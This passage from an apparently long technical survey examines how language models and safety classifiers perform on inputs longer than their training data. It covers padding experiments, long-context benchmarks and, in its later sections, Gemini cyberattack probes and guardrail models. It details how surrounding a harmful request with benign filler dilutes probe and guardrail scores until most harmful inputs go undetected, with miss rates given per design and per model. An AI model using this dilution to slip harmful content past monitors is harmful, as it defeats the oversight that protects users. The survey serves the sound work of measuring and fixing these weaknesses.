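A model may also have had useful training on a different task. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse. Models trained only on this task failed on longer numbers. Other models were also trained on two partial tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and marking where carries occur. Many of these models could do full additions of up to about 32 digits, despite never training on full additions longer than 16.

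Subtraction at 32 digits helped in the same way, and similar effects appeared in string editing and mazes. Results varied between random seeds, and the effect was strongest when the two training lengths were within a factor of two of each other.

The extra task helps only if it shares some computation with the main task. Cai and colleagues tested whether seeing longer inputs was enough by replacing the partial tasks with one that looked like addition but only required copying the first number. The model still trained on long inputs and high position numbers, but it could no longer add numbers longer than those in its addition training. Long examples of string reversal likewise did not help with copying longer strings. In the successful cases, the two tasks tended to use the same attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer.

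Something similar may happen during pretraining. Cai and colleagues took checkpoints of SmolLM-360M, a small open language model, from 160,000 to 2.56 million steps into its pretraining. They fine-tuned each one on short examples of reversed addition and of finding the shortest path through a maze. Models fine-tuned from later checkpoints generalised further. Before fine-tuning, the model got almost no additions right, and the maze task used tokens that were new to it. Showing that a model can't already do a task therefore doesn't rule out help from pretraining. The experiment doesn't show what helped, though.

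When a small transformer is trained from scratch on one task, the out-of-distribution lengths are clear. For a pretrained model, "the longest training length" could mean the longest text of any kind, the longest instance of the task, or the longest instance of a related task. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 16-digit additions and tests it on 32-digit ones. The test problems are longer than any in the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data may have contained 30-digit subtractions. If the model passes, it may have combined what it learned from short additions with what it learned from long subtractions, instead of extending what it learned from short additions alone.

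If pretraining has already given the short-trained model some relevant practice at the longer length, the extrapolation gap measures only what the longer fine-tuning examples add. The gap can then be close to zero even if a model without that pretraining would fail completely. Researchers who want to know what short examples alone can teach have to train a model from scratch, or at least compare the effects of related and unrelated long tasks. A long context window doesn't show that a model has had such practice, because the model may have trained on very long texts without doing the task, or anything like it, at that length.

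## Testing pretrained models by lengthening the input and keeping the task fixed

Outside researchers can't train a matched-length control for a commercial language model, and they rarely know its training lengths. So they take questions that the model answers well, add padding (text that doesn't change the task or the answer), and ask again.

Padding lengthens the input while keeping the number of reasoning steps fixed, which longer sums or puzzles can't do. If accuracy falls, the added text must have caused the fall. But the test doesn't measure extrapolation, because the padded input may be no longer than the texts the model trained on. It gives the whole drop in accuracy, A_S(m) − A_S(n) in the earlier decomposition, without dividing it into parts. A model trained on padded questions might do just as badly, since finding two facts in a long text is harder than reading them on their own.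 A model that can answer a two-step question in a long text may also still fail on a question with 200 steps.

### What padding changes

Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens of facts followed by a short question, and a researcher inserts 9,800 tokens between the two. This makes the input about fifty times as long and reduces the share that bears on the answer to about 2%, which is called dilution. It also moves the facts far from the question, and the new text may distract the model. The researcher needs a separate comparison to measure the effect of each change.

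| What changes | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Total length | The original input against one that repeats the relevant text up to the target length |
| Dilution | Repeated relevant text against neutral text of the same length, with the facts next to the question in both |
| Distance | The same padding placed before the facts or between the facts and the question |
| Distracting content | Neutral padding against padding that resembles the facts, with the same length and positions |

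None of these comparisons is perfect. For example, repeating the facts gives the model more chances to read them, which could hide some of the harm caused by the longer input.

The formula for attention weights suggests why the kind of padding matters. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the weight on the relevant text as

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

where s* is the attention score of the relevant text and the s_j are the scores of everything else. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 points higher than each padding token. It gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 padding tokens, but only 9% among 30,000. If the difference is 12 points, it still gets 84% among 30,000. A single extra token with the same score as the relevant one, however, reduces its weight to less than half in every case. A few close competitors can therefore do more damage than thousands of unrelated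 tokens.

### The same questions at 250 to 3,000 tokens

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) published the first clear version of this design in *Same Task, More Tokens*. They wrote 300 true-or-false questions that each require combining two facts. In one task, the text says that a person is in a certain room and that the room has a marble floor, and the model has to determine whether the person is in a marble-floored room. Each fact begins a short paragraph. Levy and colleagues then made versions of each question with about 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens.

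The five models tested included GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Their average accuracy fell from 92% on the shortest inputs to 68% on inputs of 3,000 tokens, which is far below the models' maximum input lengths. Guessing gives 50%, and when corrected for guessing as before, accuracy fell from 84% to 36%.

The padding was copies of the two key paragraphs, paragraphs from other questions in the same task, or passages from books. Accuracy fell even with copies, when the input contained nothing irrelevant and the needed facts were never far away. This is evidence that length itself lowers accuracy, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy with copies than with irrelevant text. (The section on safety classifiers describes a similar control with repeated text.) Levy and colleagues had expected book passages to be easier for the models to ignore than paragraphs from the same task, but book passages usually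 lowered accuracy more.

Most models did better when the two key paragraphs were next to each other, and often did best when the pair came last. Accuracy still declined with length in every arrangement.

Some errors were failures to follow instructions. As inputs got longer, models more often replied that the text didn't contain enough information, which counted as wrong, and some answered "false" too often. When asked to reason step by step, models were also more likely on longer inputs to give the answer before the reasoning or to leave out one of the facts. Step-by-step prompting usually raised accuracy, but the benefit grew with length only for GPT-4.

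Levy and colleagues also had the models predict the next word of the same texts. As the texts got longer, the models got better at this and worse at the reasoning task, with a correlation of −0.95 between next-word accuracy and reasoning accuracy. Measuring next-word prediction on long texts therefore can't replace testing the task itself.

### Errors that remain when the model can find the facts

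A model might fail on a padded question because it can't find the relevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by asking models to recite the relevant text and the question word for word and, in a separate run, to solve the problem. With essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without padding, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

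Being able to recite a fact on request doesn't prove that the model uses it when solving the problem. Du and colleagues therefore tried to remove the distraction. First they replaced the essays with spaces. Then they masked the padding, which means that the model couldn't attend to it at all but the question kept its distant position. These are the results for Llama with 30,000 tokens of padding, as changes in percentage points:

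| Task | Accuracy without padding | Spaces | Masked padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed variables | 97.0% | −48 | −50.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% | −7 | −19.6 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 57.3% | −19.4 | −50.0 |

To control for the distance between the facts and the question, Du and colleagues also put the spaces before the facts, so that the question immediately followed the facts. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B, the other small open model they tested. They concluded that input length hurts performance even without retrieval errors or distraction.

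Commercial models of the time were mostly less sensitive to the spaces. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and 7.0 on GSM8K, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K. Claude's score on MMLU fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, which is below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. A score that low suggests that Claude often gave no answer, or none that the scoring could recognise, so it is a poor measure of Claude's ability to solve the problems.

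Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had the model copy out the relevant text, then gave it a short prompt containing only that copy and the question. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. The remedy works only when the model can find the relevant text.

### Are masked text and blank space neutral?

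On two of the three tasks, Llama did much worse with masked padding than with visible spaces. This suggests that distraction isn't the only problem, since hiding the padding should otherwise have helped. Liu argues that masking creates its own problem by leaving a gap of thousands of positions, which the model never encounters in training. If so, masking tests an unfamiliar arrangement of positions as well as length.

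Liu tested this with a simpler task. The text contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model has to supply the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text around the sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same text, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%. The model could evidently handle the distance, so the drop in accuracy under masking can't be attributed to length.

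Spaces have a similar problem. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without padding and 57.5% with neutral text that brought the input to 4,096 tokens, but 36.0% with spaces. Long runs of spaces are probably rare in training data. This weakens the distance control of Du and colleagues, which also used spaces. But Liu didn't test visible neutral text on MMLU at greater lengths, and none of Liu's models had more than 7 billion parameters. The experiments show that masking and blank space are poor controls, but not that length is harmless in reasoning tasks.

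Liu attributes most retrieval failures to distraction by competing content. Filling the text with sentences of the same form, such as ones giving codes for other nouns, reduced accuracy to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. This is weaker evidence for distraction than it appears, because many of the added sentences gave a different code for the same noun. A 32,000-token text contained about 50 of these conflicting sentences on average, and nothing marked the original code as the correct one.

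The question therefore no longer had a single correct answer, which breaks the rule that padding must leave the task unchanged. If the model split its probability evenly among 51 codes, the right code would get about 2%. In the median trial, the right code kept just under 1% of the probability it had without padding, so much of the loss may come from the contradictions. In shorter texts without contradictions, accuracy was 97% to 100%. Liu couldn't check this at greater lengths, because every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction.

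### Newer models and harder problems

Padding still affects recent reasoning models. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put a long passage of Shakespeare before each of 400 olympiad mathematics problems and before each problem in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This placement kept each problem's facts and question together.

| Model | Olympiad accuracy, alone → padded | Change in reasoning length | GPQA accuracy, alone → padded |
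|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% → 67.8% | −43% | 85.1% → 82.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 67.0% | −32% | 84.1% → 82.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% → 64.0% | −51% | 78.3% → 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% → 80.3% | −14% | 89.6% → 89.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% → 70.8% | −21% | 81.6% → 78.0% |

(The reasoning lengths are for the olympiad problems.)

The effect varies widely between models. Gemini's loss on the olympiad problems was 10 problems out of 400 and could be chance, while gpt-oss-120b lost more than 20 points on GPQA. In closer tests of Gemma and gpt-oss-120b, the losses were mostly on problems that were already moderately or very difficult, so a padding test with easy questions could miss them.

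All the models wrote less reasoning after the passage. In an older model, Qwen3-32B, most of the missing text would have come after the first candidate answer, where a model usually checks its work. To find out whether the prompt caused this directly, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from existing reasoning traces and had the model write the ending again. It finished within 64 tokens in 21% of cases without padding and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of padding, although the reasoning up to the cut was identical. Some of the loss on padded problems may therefore come from another kind of early stopping.

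Padding had little effect in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), which examined prompts that ask a model to process many items at once. Adding filler such as "The sky is blue" more than doubled the length of these prompts, but average success stayed about the same when the number of items was fixed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) compared four kinds of padding, each placed before or after the task. Some models were much more sensitive than others, with especially large drops when the padding was English text. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), covered in a later section, reports that the type and position of padding also change the results in tests of agents. A result with one kind of filler is therefore weak evidence about other kinds.

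### Scores relative to short inputs

Suppose two models score 60% and 50% on long inputs. The first may handle length better, or it may just be better at the task. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, proposed separating the two by comparing each model with itself. They take the model's average score at 2K, 4K and 6K tokens as its base ability, B, and define its relative score at a longer length l as

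LongScore_l = (S_l − B) / B

where S_l is its score at that length. To lengthen an input, they mix the relevant article with others of the same kind. They also remove questions that a model can answer without the text, since padding can't hide an answer that the model already knows.

The raw and relative scores can rank models in opposite orders. Qwen2.5-14B had a base score of 59.1 and averaged 40.7 over lengths from 8K to 128K, so its relative score was (40.7 − 59.1) / 59.1, or −31%. Llama-3.1-8B had a base score of 44.0 and averaged 36.3, which gives about −17%. Qwen did better on the long inputs, but Llama kept more of its short-input performance. On these averages, Qwen is still the better choice for long documents. The relative score is more useful for comparing methods of extending a model's input length, since those methods may start from models of different ability.

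Yang and colleagues warn that relative scores fluctuate when the base score is low. Relative scores can also mislead if the task allows guessing. Suppose one model falls from 100% to 75% on yes-or-no questions and another from 60% to 50%. The second has fallen to chance, but it looks more robust because its relative score is −17% and the first model's is −25%. After correcting for guessing, the first has lost half of its performance and the second has lost all of it.

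Like a simple padding test, a relative score doesn't show whether a model does worse on longer inputs because they are harder or because their length is unfamiliar. For example, Yang and colleagues used YaRN to extend Qwen2.5-14B's original limit of 32K tokens to 128K, and some of the model's decline may be due to that extension.

### Varying length and reasoning steps separately

A padding test with easy questions can understate the harm from added text. Suppose padding lowers a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 98%. Under the pⁿ baseline, accuracy on a two-step problem falls by only two points, from 98% to 96%. On a 30-step problem it falls from 74% to 55%. At 300 steps the difference is small again, because the model fails almost every time with or without padding. Researchers need to test several numbers of steps at each length to see the full effect.

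*GSM-Infinite* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a grid of this kind from school mathematics problems. A program generates each problem as a network of quantities, some of which depend on others, then turns it into a story, for example about animals in zoos. The difficulty is the number of operations needed to reach the answer. To lengthen the text without increasing that number, the program adds quantities that depend on the original ones but are not needed for the answer.

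At each length, the researchers plotted accuracy against the number of operations and used the area under the curve as the score. A higher score means that a model can solve problems with more operations. These are some results for models from 2024, which newer ones have since replaced:

| Model | 8K tokens | 16K tokens | 32K tokens | Share of 8K score kept at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,182 | 896 | 813 | 69% |
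| DeepSeek-V3 | 935 | 477 | 314 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 927 | 682 | 564 | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 479 | 395 | 356 | 74% |

DeepSeek-V3 scored almost twice as high as Llama at 8K but lower than Llama at 32K. Neither its ability on short problems nor its score at a single length would have predicted this reversal.

Longer inputs in this grid also add distraction, because the added quantities look just like the relevant ones. *GSM-Infinite* does this deliberately, since many benchmarks use filler that is easy to recognise and remove. On a variable-tracking task with 8,192 tokens, a system that first searched for relevant passages and gave the model at most 2,048 tokens still scored 98.4%. The same kind of search could not separate the relevant passages from the padding in *GSM-Infinite*. This padding makes the benchmark a harder test of long inputs, but a poorer measure of the effect of length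 alone.

More recent tests hold one of the two axes fixed. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave sixteen open models chains of simple rules with no irrelevant text. At 128 steps, all five instruction-tuned models without extended reasoning still got every answer right, while one small reasoning model got 70% right. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic inputs at 128K tokens and made the tasks harder. Models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several of the basic versions, but performance fell sharply as the tasks got harder. So these models often fail when a task combines many steps with a long text, though neither is enough on its own to make them fail.

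### Advertised and usable length

Developers advertise a context window, the maximum number of tokens a model accepts. According to a timeline in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), this limit grew from 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to 1 million for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 million for Grok 4.20 in early 2026. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the window is only an input limit, and that retrieval and reasoning can fail at different lengths within it.

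A model's usable length can be defined as the greatest tested length up to which it keeps a chosen share of its short-input score. This length depends on the share chosen, as shown by the RULER scores that Yang and colleagues give for four older models. The table uses each model's score at 4K as its short-input score.

| Model | Advertised window | Keeps 90% of its score up to | Keeps 80% up to |
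|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128K | 64K | 64K |
| Yi-34B | 200K | 32K | 128K |
| Phi-3-medium | 128K | 32K | 64K |
| LWM-7B | 1M | 8K | 64K |

(The tests stopped at 128K.)

The model with the largest window has the shortest usable length at the 90% level. At the 80% level, Yi overtakes Llama. Anyone reporting a usable length therefore needs to specify the threshold as well as the task, and explain what happened to inputs that exceeded the window. *ATLAS* (2026), which tests 26 models at eight lengths, cuts text out of the middle of these inputs, so the model may never receive the relevant part.

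The task matters at least as much for current models. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8K to 512K tokens. At 512K, leading commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, recalled facts from the text almost perfectly, but on tasks like tracking balls under swapped cups they often did no better than simple baselines such as guessing. On the paper's new tasks, some of the models compared at 8K and 128K lost up to 80% of their 8K score at the longer length.

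Unlike padding tests, these tasks require more work as the input gets longer. A longer cup game contains more swaps, so accuracy would fall even if the error rate per swap stayed the same. The benchmark's other tasks avoid this problem. In one, the model reads a chess player's past games and predicts the player's next move. Longer inputs contain more games to learn from, which should make the prediction easier. Performance on these other tasks still declined at long lengths, which compounding errors can't easily explain. However, some reasoning models ran out of output tokens before they answered, so the test's output limit may explain part of the decline.

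*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that in long searches, too, four leading models gave up or offered uncertain, wrong answers well before their context windows were full.

A larger window can still help. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8, with windows of 200K and 1 million tokens, on 42 long agent tasks. The version with the larger window was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after twelve, even though both could save notes and files outside the window. This is compatible with the declines in the other tests, because a model may use information less well in a very long input than in a short one and still do better than a model that has had to discard it.

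## Safety classifiers on inputs longer than their training data

Developers often use a separate classifier to check what users send to a language model and what the model writes back. The two main kinds are guardrail models and probes. A guardrail model is a language model fine-tuned to label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. A probe reads the main model's internal activations, one vector for each token, and turns them into a single score. If the score is above a threshold, the system treats the input as harmful.

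Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the main model already computes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job.

Guardrail models and probes both learn mostly from short text, because most labelled examples are short. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) collected 17 public benchmarks for guardrail models. Across these benchmarks, the average prompt ranged from 8 to 182 words and the average response from 60 to 272. Probes also need a lot of memory for long inputs, because an input of a million tokens produces a million vectors.

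A classifier can fail by missing harmful inputs or by raising false alarms on benign ones. Recall is the share of harmful inputs it catches, so a miss rate of 10% is a recall of 90%.

### The same probe trained with and without long inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them single short prompts. To test the probes on long inputs, they padded harmful requests with large amounts of code from public repositories. They padded ordinary coding requests the same way, which produced benign prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The padding didn't change the correct label for either kind of request.

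One of these probes, an attention probe, takes a weighted average over the tokens. It missed 9.98% of the short harmful prompts and 87.88% of the long ones. A second attention probe, trained on long prompts as well as short ones, missed 9.40% of the short harmful prompts and 1.34% of the long ones.

The second probe is a matched-length control for the first, and its success shows that long prompts weren't too hard for this kind of probe. In the earlier decomposition, the extrapolation gap is 86.5 points, which is larger than the 77.9-point drop in the first probe's recall because the control did better on long prompts than on short ones. The long test used different harmful requests, which may have been easier to recognise. This doesn't affect the gap, which compares the two probes on long prompts only.

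Besides training on longer data, the control probe trained in smaller batches, because the long data didn't fit in memory, and a different researcher evaluated it. But the two probes had almost the same miss rate on short prompts, so the batch size and the change of evaluator are unlikely to explain the 86-point gap on long ones. The control also flagged only 1.17% of long benign prompts, so it didn't achieve its low miss rate by flagging everything.

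Some of the gap may come from the thresholds, which Kramár and colleagues set for each probe using short prompts. The first probe flagged none of the long benign prompts, which suggests that its scores were low for long prompts in general. A lower threshold for long inputs might have caught more of the harmful ones. This would still be a failure to extrapolate, but changing the threshold would be much easier than retraining the probe.

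### Averages and maxima

A probe has to combine information from up to a million tokens into one score, and the simplest way is to average the token scores. Suppose it scores each token of a 100-token harmful request at +5 and each token of ordinary code at −1, and flags any input with an average above 0. The request alone averages 5. Adding 500 tokens of code lowers the average to 0, so the probe no longer flags the input, and adding 900,000 lowers it to almost −1. The harmful tokens still score +5, but they now make up a tiny share of the average.

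An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but as in a language model's attention, the weights sum to 1, so adding other tokens reduces the relevant tokens' share. Suppose the 100 harmful tokens have attention scores 6 points higher than those of the code. They get 80% of the weight when there are 10,000 tokens of code, but only 4% when there are 900,000. With the token scores above, the probe's output falls from 3.8 to −0.7.

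A difference of 10 points would have given them 71% of the weight even among 900,000 tokens. Among 10,000 tokens, both differences work well, so training on short prompts does little to push the probe toward the larger one. The numbers are invented, but they show how a probe trained only on short prompts can fail on long ones, because it hasn't learned weights strong enough to offset the dilution.

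Kramár and colleagues also replaced the average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe has several heads, each of which scores every token in its own way. It takes the highest token score from each head and adds them up:

score = Σ_h max_j v_hj

Here v_hj is the score that head h gives to token j. Adding benign tokens can't lower a maximum, so it can't dilute the harmful ones.

It can raise the maximum, though. If each benign token has a probability q of triggering a false alarm by itself, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in n tokens is

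1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an error, the probability of at least one error is about 1% for 10,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real probability should rise more slowly, but a classifier that takes the maximum score over a long input still has many more chances to go wrong.

A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments uses windows of ten tokens, with attention weights inside each window. The table compares it with other designs.

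| How the probe combines tokens | Short harmful missed | Long harmful missed | Short benign flagged | Long benign flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
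| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Highest window average | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% | 2.64% |

(The overall error also includes results on other kinds of prompts.)

The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long harmful prompt but also flagged 82.14% of the benign ones, which makes it useless as a filter. The other MultiMax probe flagged far fewer benign prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 random seeds and kept the probe that did best on validation data, but results for maximum-based designs varied widely between seeds. The number of heads may therefore explain little of the difference between the two MultiMax probes.

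Results on short harmful prompts don't predict how a probe will perform on long ones. The attention probe and the 20-head MultiMax probe have miss rates within half a percentage point of each other on short prompts, but they fail on long prompts in opposite ways.

Probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct provide similar evidence. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 of these probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike the training data. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe that averaged over all the answer's tokens scored 0.58 in-distribution, and one that used only the last token scored 0.57. The same designs scored 0.25 and 0.09 when trained on a different task from the one in the test.

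Averaging was more robust here, which qualifies the case against it. It probably works well when most tokens carry some of the signal. When Stacey and colleagues also averaged over the prompt's tokens, the in-distribution score fell to 0.33. This is consistent with averaging diluting the signal, although they didn't vary length separately, and their probes weren't designed to detect harm.

### How an overall error hides a length failure

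The overall error in the table is a weighted average of nine error rates, so it can obscure a high rate among them. The standard attention probe has an overall error of 3.53%, only slightly worse than the 2.38% of the probe trained on long prompts, but it misses 88% of long harmful prompts.

Kramár and colleagues count false alarms on ordinary benign prompts much more heavily than misses, because real attacks are rare and the researchers want almost no ordinary users to be affected. The paper lists weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on benign prompts that look like attacks. However, its published totals match a weight of 2 for misses, not 5. With that weight, two ordinary benign categories at 50, two attack-like benign categories at 2, and five harmful categories at 2 add up to 114.

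Missing every long harmful prompt would therefore add only 2/114, or about 1.8 percentage points, to the overall error, while flagging every long benign prompt would add 50/114, or about 44 points. This is why the attention probe ranks well ahead of the first MultiMax probe (3.53% against 5.35%), even though the MultiMax probe catches nearly all long harmful prompts. If misses had a weight of 5, the two attention probes would have overall errors of about 7.3% and 3.9%. The difference would be larger, but it still wouldn't show which prompts the first probe misses.

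Weighting false alarms heavily is reasonable if the alternative is blocking thousands of ordinary users. But a developer who reports only the weighted total can't tell whether a probe makes a few more errors at every length or has stopped working at one. Reporting misses and false alarms separately for each length would show the difference without changing the weights.

### Paying for long data, in training or in testing

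Training on long prompts worked well, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Even a large cluster of accelerators couldn't hold all the activations in its fast memory, so Kramár and colleagues had to keep moving data in and out during training. A single probe still costs little to train, but the increase matters to a team that trains thousands. In one search, the researchers tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs and keeps the better ones.

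They argue that a better design can replace long training data. The best AlphaEvolve probe trained only on short data and had an overall error of 2.53%, close to the 2.38% of the attention probe trained on long prompts. The gap was larger on long harmful prompts, where the AlphaEvolve probe missed 4.76% and the attention probe missed 1.34%. AlphaEvolve's search also used error on some long prompts to choose between designs, so long prompts influenced the final probe even though it never trained on them.

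The savings therefore apply to training but not to testing. Several of the designs trained on short data missed most long harmful prompts or flagged most long benign ones, and a developer could find this out only by running them on long inputs.

Another option is to use the probe as a first filter and send only uncertain cases to a language model. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, this system sent fewer than 10% of prompts to the language model and had a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. It would still miss a harmful long prompt if dilution pushed the prompt's score far below the threshold, because the probe would classify it as clearly benign and not send it to the language model.

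The language model itself may also perform worse on long inputs. When prompted to classify requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of short harmful prompts and 6.06% of long ones. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 11.37% of the short prompts and 55.41% of the long ones.

### Guardrail models from 256 to 32,768 words

Guardrail models lose recall at much shorter lengths than the million-token prompts in the Gemini study. Chen and colleagues tested 13 of them in 15 configurations, because two models have both a strict and a loose setting. They took harmful and harmless texts from the 17 benchmarks and surrounded them with passages from English Wikipedia to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. The correct label depends only on the original text. The table shows six of the configurations.

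| Guardrail model | Harmful caught at 256 words | At 4,096 | At 32,768 | Harmless passed at 256 words | At 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 84.8% | 95.3% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 92.6% | 98.6% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 100% |
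| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |

Average recall across the 13 models fell from 76.04% to 25.10%, using the strict setting for models that have two. The share of harmless inputs correctly labelled safe changed by about one point on average across the 15 configurations. So as inputs got longer, most of the guardrails increasingly labelled everything safe rather than becoming erratic. At 32,768 words, ShieldGemma labelled every input safe.

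WildGuard failed differently. At the greatest length, about 40% of its outputs didn't follow the required format, and Chen and colleagues counted these as wrong whatever the correct label was. A system could instead block any input for which WildGuard's output can't be read, which would stop more of the harmful inputs but also many harmless ones.

The longest inputs may exceed some of these models' context windows. WildGuard is built on Mistral-7B, which has a window of 32,000 tokens, and 32,768 English words usually take more tokens than that. But WildGuard had already lost most of its recall at 4,096 words, well within the window.

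Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six of the models, replacing the Wikipedia filler with conversations, computer code and Chinese text, and recall still fell by 33 to 41 points between the shortest and longest inputs.

### How much of the loss comes from dilution?

To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues filled a second set of inputs with copies of the harmful text. This repeated-text control is like the one in the last section. The results below are averages over the same 13 models.

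| What fills the input | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless Wikipedia text | 76.04% | 25.10% | 50.94 points |
| Copies of the harmful text | 85.41% | 67.50% | 17.91 points |

Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause. Taken at face value, length alone would account for about 18 of the 51 points and dilution for the other 33.

Repeating the harmful text gives the guardrail more chances to detect it. A 100-word passage, for example, appears about 328 times in the longest inputs. The true effect of length could therefore be larger than 18 points. It could also be smaller, because the guardrail has probably never been trained on text made of hundreds of copies of one passage. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 18 points may reflect the limits of the models' context windows or unfamiliar positions.

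In a second experiment, which avoids repetition, Chen and colleagues masked everything except the harmful text and the model's standard instructions in six models. Recall on inputs of about 8,000 to 32,000 words rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. Masking can itself cause errors, as the last section explained, but this rise is good evidence that the filler had been lowering recall.

When they instead masked the harmful text and left the same amount of filler visible, the models still labelled 24.0% of the inputs unsafe. Some of the 47.8% in the unmasked test may therefore also be lucky guesses, so the models may have recognised even less of the harmful text than their recall suggests.

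Chen and colleagues also looked for the mechanism inside these models. As inputs with Wikipedia filler grew from 256 to 32,768 words, attention to the harmful text at the point of decision fell by a factor of three to five. They then multiplied the attention to harmful text by eight in the 5% of attention heads that focused on it most consistently. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. These heads contribute to detection, but strengthening them recovers only a small part of the lost recall.

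Tests of general-purpose language models are another way to avoid the repetition problem. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave Llama-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models numbered lists of sentences from social media and other online comments and asked which were harmful. When they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, both recall and precision (the share of flagged sentences that were harmful) fell.

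The fall in precision is weak evidence, because adding harmless sentences lowers precision even if the models classify each sentence as before. Suppose a model catches 8 of 10 harmful sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Its precision is 89% (8 of 9 flagged sentences) when the list has 10 harmless sentences, and 30% (8 of 27) when it has 190. The added harmless sentences can't explain the fall in recall, which is measured only on the harmful ones.

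Ghorbanpour and Fraser also kept the length fixed and increased the share of harmful sentences from 5% to 50%, and recall rose. Each harmful sentence counted separately, so adding more didn't give the model extra chances to catch any particular one, unlike the repeated copies in *LongGuard*. This supports the idea that dilution matters even at a constant length, though not conclusively, because a model that finds several harmful sentences may become more likely to flag others. Recall fell as the prompts got longer, which suggests that length matters too.

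The study is limited as evidence about guardrails because it tested general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most prompts had only 600 to 6,000 tokens, and listing every harmful sentence is a different task from giving one verdict. Still, Ghorbanpour and Fraser found the same pattern in all three models and for hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments.

Even if dilution causes most of the loss in guardrail models, the loss could be an extrapolation failure, because none of these experiments included a guardrail trained on long, diluted inputs. The Gemini control shows that such training can almost eliminate the problem for an attention probe, so it would be worth trying on guardrail models. It might help them less, though, because a guardrail model has to find and judge the harmful text with its own network.

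### Checking long inputs in pieces

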